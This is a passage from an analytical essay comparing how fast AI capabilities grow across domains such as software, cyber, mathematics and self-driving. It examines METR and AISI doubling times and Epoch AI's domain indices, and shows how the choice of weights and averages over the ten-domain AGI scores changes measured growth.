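With β at 0.6, METR's average, the 50 per cent horizon is about 5 times as long as the 80 per cent horizon. As long as β stays the same, both horizons grow at the same rate. In *Against the METR graph*, a harsh critique of the measure, Witkin grants that models have improved at similar rates at both thresholds. A single release can still depart from this pattern. Claude Opus 4.5 set a record at 50 per cent, but its 80 per cent horizon was about the same as older models'.

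The table puts the estimates side by side.

| Domain | Date of estimate | Success rate | Doubling time | Growth factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics contests | July 2025 | 50% | About 3 months | 16 |
| Software, since 2019 | January 2026 | 50% | 196 days | 3.6 |
| Software, since late 2024 | May 2026 | 80% | 4.2 months | 7.2 |
| Cyber | November 2025 | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 2.8 |
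| Cyber, since late 2024 | February 2026 | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9 |
| Self-driving | July 2025 | Time between failures | About 20 months | 1.5 |

The long software series comes from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which combines new estimates with older ones for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 because METR did not re-estimate those models with its new tasks. AISI calculated the 4.2 months figure from METR's data, and it drops to 4.0 when Claude Mythos Preview is included.

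Since late 2024, software and cyber have grown at nearly the same rate. AISI's estimate of the doubling time for cyber ranges from 4.1 to 5.0 months when any one model is left out, and the 4.2 months for software falls within that range. An index with 90 per cent of its weight on software and 10 per cent on cyber would grow by a factor of 7.1 a year, compared with 6.0 if the weights were swapped. If self-driving replaced cyber, the same two sets of weights would give factors of 6.7 and 2.1.

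AISI's revision of its cyber estimate is larger than the gap between cyber and software. In three months, its estimated doubling time for cyber fell from 8 months to 4.7, which doubles the yearly growth factor. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, performed well above both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they marked the start of a faster trend. Mythos Preview completed all six tasks longer than 8 hours on every attempt, so the tests could no longer be used to find where it would start to fail.

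AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, to keep results comparable and low enough to measure. Newer models gain more from a larger token allowance, so the limit probably lowers the measured growth rate as well as the measured level of capability. METR, by contrast, gave models enough computing for their performance to plateau. With equal allowances, measured capability might grow faster in cyber than in software.

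Software estimates are also very noisy over short periods. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR estimates Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66. If GPT-5's 3.5 hours is exact, the horizon grew by a factor of between 1.4 and 19 in the six months between the two models, so the doubling time could have been anywhere from six weeks to nearly a year.

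### Tests and real work

Growth may also differ between tests and real work in a single domain. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses OpenAI's data on research tasks inside the company. In September 2026 he read OpenAI's task horizon as flat for the year. With newer data, he finds that the 80 per cent horizon grew between June and October, but far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart or the forecast scenario *AI 2027* implied.

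If performance on OpenAI's own research tasks is read as flat, its growth factor would be 1, compared with 7 or 8 for METR's software tasks. An index would then depend more on how it weights real work against tests than on how it weights software against cyber. The newer data narrow the gap in growth factors but don't close it. They cover only four months at one company, and staff may give models messier tasks as the models improve, which would make progress look slower.

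METR's tasks differ from office work in that a computer scores them, they involve no other agents, and few of them penalize mistakes. METR also says that its horizons correspond to the work of someone new to a job, such as a recent hire or a remote contractor. If these differences shorten every model's horizon by the same factor, horizons grow at the same rate on tests and in the office. In 2025 METR said it did not know whether the gap was constant, and Naam's evidence suggests that it is widening.

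The same doubt applies to METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR cautioned that the index it used covers tasks that are easy to check and might exaggerate the real improvement.

### Epoch AI's indices for single domains

Epoch AI publishes separate versions of the ECI for mathematics, software engineering and cyber, but its *Domain-specific ECI* explains why these don't directly show how fast each domain is growing. Each index keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general ECI and re-estimates only the models' capabilities, using their scores in that domain. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well in mathematics as one would expect of a model with a general score of 160. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, the five-point gap is a lead of about four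 months.

Holding the slopes fixed hides any lasting difference in growth. Suppose models gain 4 units a year in mathematics and 1 unit in coding. The general fit gives each model only one capability value; suppose that value rises by 2 units a year. Predicted scores depend on slope times distance, so the fit can match the mathematics scores with a slope of 2 and the coding scores with a slope of ½. When Epoch AI then refits mathematics alone with its slope fixed at 2, the yearly gain is 4 / 2 = 2 units. For coding, it is 1 / ½ = 2 units. Both indices rise at the same rate as the general one, although mathematics improved four times as fast as coding.

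Epoch AI says that these indices cannot show long-term differences between domains. They can still show a sudden jump in one domain, or that a company's models have gone from weak to strong in it. The cyber version follows the same procedure after a new joint fit with 34 extra benchmarks.

Human scores on the same tests could provide an outside standard for comparing growth in different abilities. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on the LessWrong forum, estimates four abilities instead of one and includes nine levels of human performance, from the average person to committees of experts. A year's gain in each ability could then be expressed as a fraction of the distance from an average person to an expert. But the placement of the human levels is still uncertain. On fluid intelligence, four of the model's ten runs placed them differently, by enough to move the dates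 at which AI would overtake the top levels by months or even years.

### Ten domains from GPT-4 to GPT-5

The scores in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) cover enough domains to test how much the weights matter. The paper defines artificial general intelligence as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten abilities, based on a leading theory of human intelligence, and weights each at 10 per cent. In the table, 100 means human level.

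| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80 | 90 | 1.1 |
| Reading and writing | 60 | 100 | 1.7 |
| Mathematics | 40 | 100 | 2.5 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 70 | Undefined |
| Working memory | 20 | 40 | 2.0 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 | Undefined |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 40 | 40 | 1.0 |
| Vision | 0 | 40 | Undefined |
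| Hearing | 0 | 60 | Undefined |
| Speed | 30 | 30 | 1.0 |

The two models are old, but as of August 2026 the project's website listed no scores for later models. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), from November, still relies on this table. The scale would also miss much of the progress since then. GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics, so a later model that proves new theorems could not score higher there.

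With equal weights, the total rises from 27 to 57, an increase of 111 per cent over 29 months, or 36 per cent a year. An obvious alternative is to leave out vision and hearing, because many people use AI only for text. The November paper gives some support for treating them separately, since it sorts the other eight domains into two broad components and puts vision and hearing in neither. Equal weights on those eight give a rise from 33.8 to 58.8, or 74 per cent.

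Other reasonable weights make less difference. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) recalculates each domain score with equal weights for its component skills, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues had weighted some skills more than others. GPT-5's hearing score then drops from 60 to 33, because speech recognition loses half its weight. The average of all ten recalculated scores grows by 105 per cent, close to the original 111 per cent.

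The geometric mean changes the result much more. It is zero for both models because both score zero on long-term memory storage, so its growth rate is undefined (zero divided by zero). Fourati avoids this by replacing each zero with the equivalent of 0.0001 on the scale of 0 to 100. The table shows the growth rate under this method and two other ways of handling the zeros.

| Average | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Growth | Per year |
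|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, equal weights | 27.0 | 57.0 | 111% | 36% |
| Arithmetic, without vision and hearing | 33.8 | 58.8 | 74% | 26% |
| Geometric, only domains where GPT-4 scored above zero | 40.8 | 59.2 | 45% | 17% |
| Geometric, zeros replaced by 1 | 9.3 | 38.6 | 317% | 80% |
| Geometric, zeros replaced by 0.0001 | 0.23 | 15.3 | 6,500% | 466% |

The yearly rate ranges from 17 to 466 per cent, mostly because of how zero scores are handled, and neither extreme is a good estimate of progress. GPT-4 has four zeros and GPT-5 has one, so measured growth roughly doubles each time the number substituted for zero shrinks tenfold. Dropping the four domains where GPT-4 scored zero understates growth, because it leaves out reasoning, vision and hearing, which account for 17 of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained.

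The range for the two arithmetic means, 26 to 36 per cent a year, is much narrower, but it understates how much users could differ. Growth over the whole period would have been 12.5 per cent for someone who cared only about general knowledge and 150 per cent for someone who cared only about mathematics. In points, the ten gains range from 0 for speed and long-term memory to 70 for reasoning, so any weighted average of them lies between those values.

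Fourati argues for strict averages because a general intelligence needs at least some competence in every domain. The argument is about how far one ability can replace another, and the choice of average greatly affects measured growth. If GPT-5's score for storing memories rose from 0 to 30, the arithmetic mean would rise by 5 per cent, from 57 to 60. The geometric mean, calculated with the tiny number Fourati substitutes for zero, would rise from 15 to 54.

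To avoid picking one average, Fourati takes the mean result over a continuous range of averages from harmonic to arithmetic. This gives 7 for GPT-4 and 24 for GPT-5 (using a total for GPT-5 slightly higher than the published 57), so by this measure GPT-5 is more than three times as capable. He notes that these values are close to the two models' scores on some hard reasoning tests. That is weak support, because a percentage of puzzles solved and an average of ten abilities are not in the same units.

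Such gaps also appear when no score is zero, as in the results Fourati lists on 17 benchmarks for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The arithmetic mean rises from 55.2 to 71.9, or 30 per cent, while the geometric mean rises by 86 per cent. A single mathematics contest, MathArena Apex, accounts for much of the difference, because the score there went from 0.5 to 23.4 per cent, a factor of 47. Without that contest, the arithmetic mean rises by 28 per cent and the geometric mean by 52 per cent.
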